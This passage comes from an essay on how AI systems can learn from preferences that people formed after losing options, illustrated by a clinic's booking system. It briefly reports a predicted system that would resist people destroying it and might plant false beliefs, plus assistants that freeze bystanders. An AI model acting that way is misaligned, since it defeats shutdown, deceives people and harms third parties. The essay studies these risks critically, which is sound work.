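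This measure also accounts for mistakes and ignorance. Reopening a booking page adds little to Ana's power if she hasn't heard about it, and a long menu adds little if its length makes her pick the wrong item. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a system using the measure would sometimes ask for confirmation before an irreversible act. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time, and the system waits for one confirmation before obeying.

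Two less welcome predictions are that the system would usually stop people from destroying it, and that it might give them false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals. These are mathematical results and conjectures, and Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to a companion paper.

### Which options are worth keeping?

A count of options does not measure their value. Suppose the clinic replaces the doctor with two more chat services, and the system's model counts each of the three chats as a separate goal. Ana's power rises from 1 bit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, although she can no longer have anyone examine a lump.

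Designers can group similar options or give them different weights, but they need some basis for choosing the weights. Heitzig and Potham suggest one version that weights goals by how likely the person is to have them. If the system learned those weights from Ana's current choices, the weight on seeing a doctor would shrink as she adapted. Kanwal and Tran's requirement to preserve options has the same weakness, because it applies when the system is unsure what a person wants, and a learner that has reached odds of 403 to 1 that Ana prefers chat is no longer unsure.

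Alternatively, someone could decide which options matter. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025), which simulates homelessness policy, shows how local lists can be derived from a general one. It treats being able to travel to work from an outlying neighbourhood as a specific capability that supports a central one on Nussbaum's list. The clinic could similarly derive "can be examined within a week" from bodily health. Adding three more chat services would not affect whether the clinic met this requirement.

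Such a list reflects the opinions of whoever writes it. Defenders of the approach admit this, and *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) quotes Nussbaum's description of it as "evaluative and ethical from the start". Engineers who work without a list still make value judgements. When they decide whether three chatbots count as one outcome or three, they are deciding which differences matter to patients.

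Preference learning needs judgements of this kind too. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can ask people about every possible comparison, so choosing which ones to ask about already requires a judgement about what they might care about. The clinic's questionnaire asked about chat and doctors but not about the closure. A published list at least lets patients see such a choice and object to it.

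### When useful actions close things

A system that refused to close any option would be useless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette, and every appointment Ana books is one that another patient can't have. They penalize closing options instead of banning it, so a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty. The designers then have to set the penalty's weight, β, and a penalty high enough to prevent harm may also keep the system from helping.

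*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested AI agents that could do favours for one team at the expense of an absent one. With a penalty for harming the absent team, the share of risky favours that did harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5. Automatic feedback about what an action had broken seemed to help them keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do them.

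The sleeping tablets are a harder case, since losing the reorder button left Ana better off. Rules based on her ratings could not separate this removal from the closure, but a measure of what she can do might. Without the tablets she is alert in the mornings and can drive to work, whereas the closure took away the examination and gave her no new ability. Heitzig and Potham's system would similarly weigh the power a risky option gives a person now against the power she may lose by using it.

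### One patient's options and another's

If Ana's personal assistant grabbed every free appointment for her as soon as it appeared, she would have more options and everyone else would have fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured such effects in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using small grids where an assistant helped a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the helping assistant reduced the bystander's effective empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of 400 randomly generated layouts, depending on its abilities and objective.

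When assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps, one that inferred the user's goal and pursued it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96 percent of layouts, often by freezing anyone who came near. An assistant that tried to protect the user's options instead reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 percent. These were the highest and lowest rates, and the two objectives differed little with weaker assistants.

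Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and had no significant effect in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

A sum also allows a large gain for one person to outweigh another's total loss. Heitzig and Potham limit this by combining people's power as

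P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with least. Suppose that Ana and seven other patients each have one bit. At ξ = 3, taking Ana's last bit can't be justified by any gain to the other seven. With eight others it could be. The formula does not tell the clinic what ξ should be, but it does force the designers to decide how many patients' convenience can cost Ana her doctor.

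### Standards for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging an AI system by standards suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A good receptionist books what the clinic offers and tells patients what exists, but isn't expected to maximise their satisfaction by any available means and has no authority to abolish a service. Under the same standard, the booking system could not close in-person booking even if all the ratings supported doing so.

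This seems to suit the clinic better than any formula for adding up options, because it limits what the system may decide. It works less well against the manager, whose role does include deciding which services to run. What patients agree to can also change as they adapt. If the clinic asked its patients two years after the closure, they might happily agree to a standard that doesn't include doctors. So the clinic should consult them while both services are open, and include people such as the deaf neighbour, whose reasons for using chat are different.

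Edelman and colleagues want systems to use what they call thick models of value, which represent values in more detail than a ranking allows. These would record why a person wants something and how her reasons fit together, and would try to separate lasting values from passing tastes and outside pressure. Before the closure, a thick model might record that Ana books the doctor because an examination can find things she would not notice herself. The model could flag a later ranking that no longer matched her reasons, as Bovens's criterion could. It would also show if she had stopped believing in examinations, which that criterion would miss, and staff could look into why. Edelman and colleagues list several early examples but describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

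Two recent proposals in economics would change how success is measured. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, revisits the theorem that, under certain assumptions, competitive markets leave no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem takes people's preferences as given. Perrier instead writes a person's welfare as W(x, r, s), where x is what she consumes, r is her rights over her own choices, and s is the institutions around her. Satisfying a preference that a system induced in her can then count differently from satisfying one she formed herself.

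Ana's welfare could therefore fall when she loses the right to book a doctor, even if she is content with chat. But Perrier's version of the theorem holds fixed any rights that institutions assign or protect when it compares possible outcomes. An economy in which nobody had a right to see a doctor could still count as efficient, and someone would have to argue for that right before the theorem could take it into account.

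Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, defines value as a contribution to people's lasting capabilities, and warns that AI systems can become very good at satisfying wants that they helped to create or narrow. Ruan also proposes critical thresholds below which gains elsewhere cannot make up for a loss. If access to an examination had such a threshold, contentment with chat could not compensate for falling below it. Ruan leaves the formulas and calibration for later, so the clinic can't yet use the theory to determine where the threshold lies.

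### Safeguards a clinic could adopt now

Some precautions don't require a theory of value. Researchers have tested parts of them, but I have not found a test of whether any of them protects against learning from adapted preferences.

The clinic could keep a log of disruptions alongside its preference data, recording what it removed, when, for whom, and whether patients knew. A learner could then attach the right list of options to every choice, and analysts could see which questionnaire answers came from people who had lost options. Tools for describing AI agents' actions are starting to appear. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), for example, discusses a specification and registry that classify actions by whether anyone can reverse them. The simulations of mistaken option lists show what a learner can lose without such a record, but they did not use a real log.

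A closure could also begin as a reversible trial with an end date. *POLAR* (2026) scores the actions of AI agents by whether someone can undo them. An action with an exact inverse gets full credit, one that staff can only compensate for gets less, and one with outside side effects gets none. Some actions get credit only while a stated limit holds. Closing a booking page is closer to this last kind, because anyone with the password can reopen the page, but patients adapt and doctors find other jobs while it is closed. In the running example, Ana's ratings changed in the sixth week, so a four-week trial would end before that change. Real patients will not all follow that timetable, and after Hurricane Sandy, patients who had switched hospitals often stayed at the new one even when their own reopened. The clinic should therefore keep the trial short, retain its doctors and make it easy for patients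 to return.

The clinic should reopen the option and then measure patients' preferences before using them to justify a closure. The nearest evidence comes from the psychiatric clinic that went fully remote in the pandemic. A learning system that stopped collecting data during that closure would have missed the return to in-person visits. Reopening the option for a random sample of patients would be cheaper than reopening it for all of them.

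The clinic should also seek consent from people who still have the choice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, recommends regular check-ins with users and public comparisons of assistants, so that people can give genuine consent to the one they use. It leaves the question of how AI narrows people's options to future research. A check-in after the closure would reach Ana too late. Before the closure, she can compare both services from experience and say what chat would have to be like for her to give up the doctor.

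If the clinic asks early, patients who think they can still prevent a closure may exaggerate how much they want to see a doctor, and Ana's daughter, if she is too young to book for herself, cannot consent at all. The clinic can reduce the exaggeration by asking each patient to decide only for herself and offering her a real benefit for giving up visits, such as faster replies to her chats. Patients who accept should be able to change their minds later. Those who refuse can still see a doctor, so the clinic may end up with a smaller in-person service instead of none.
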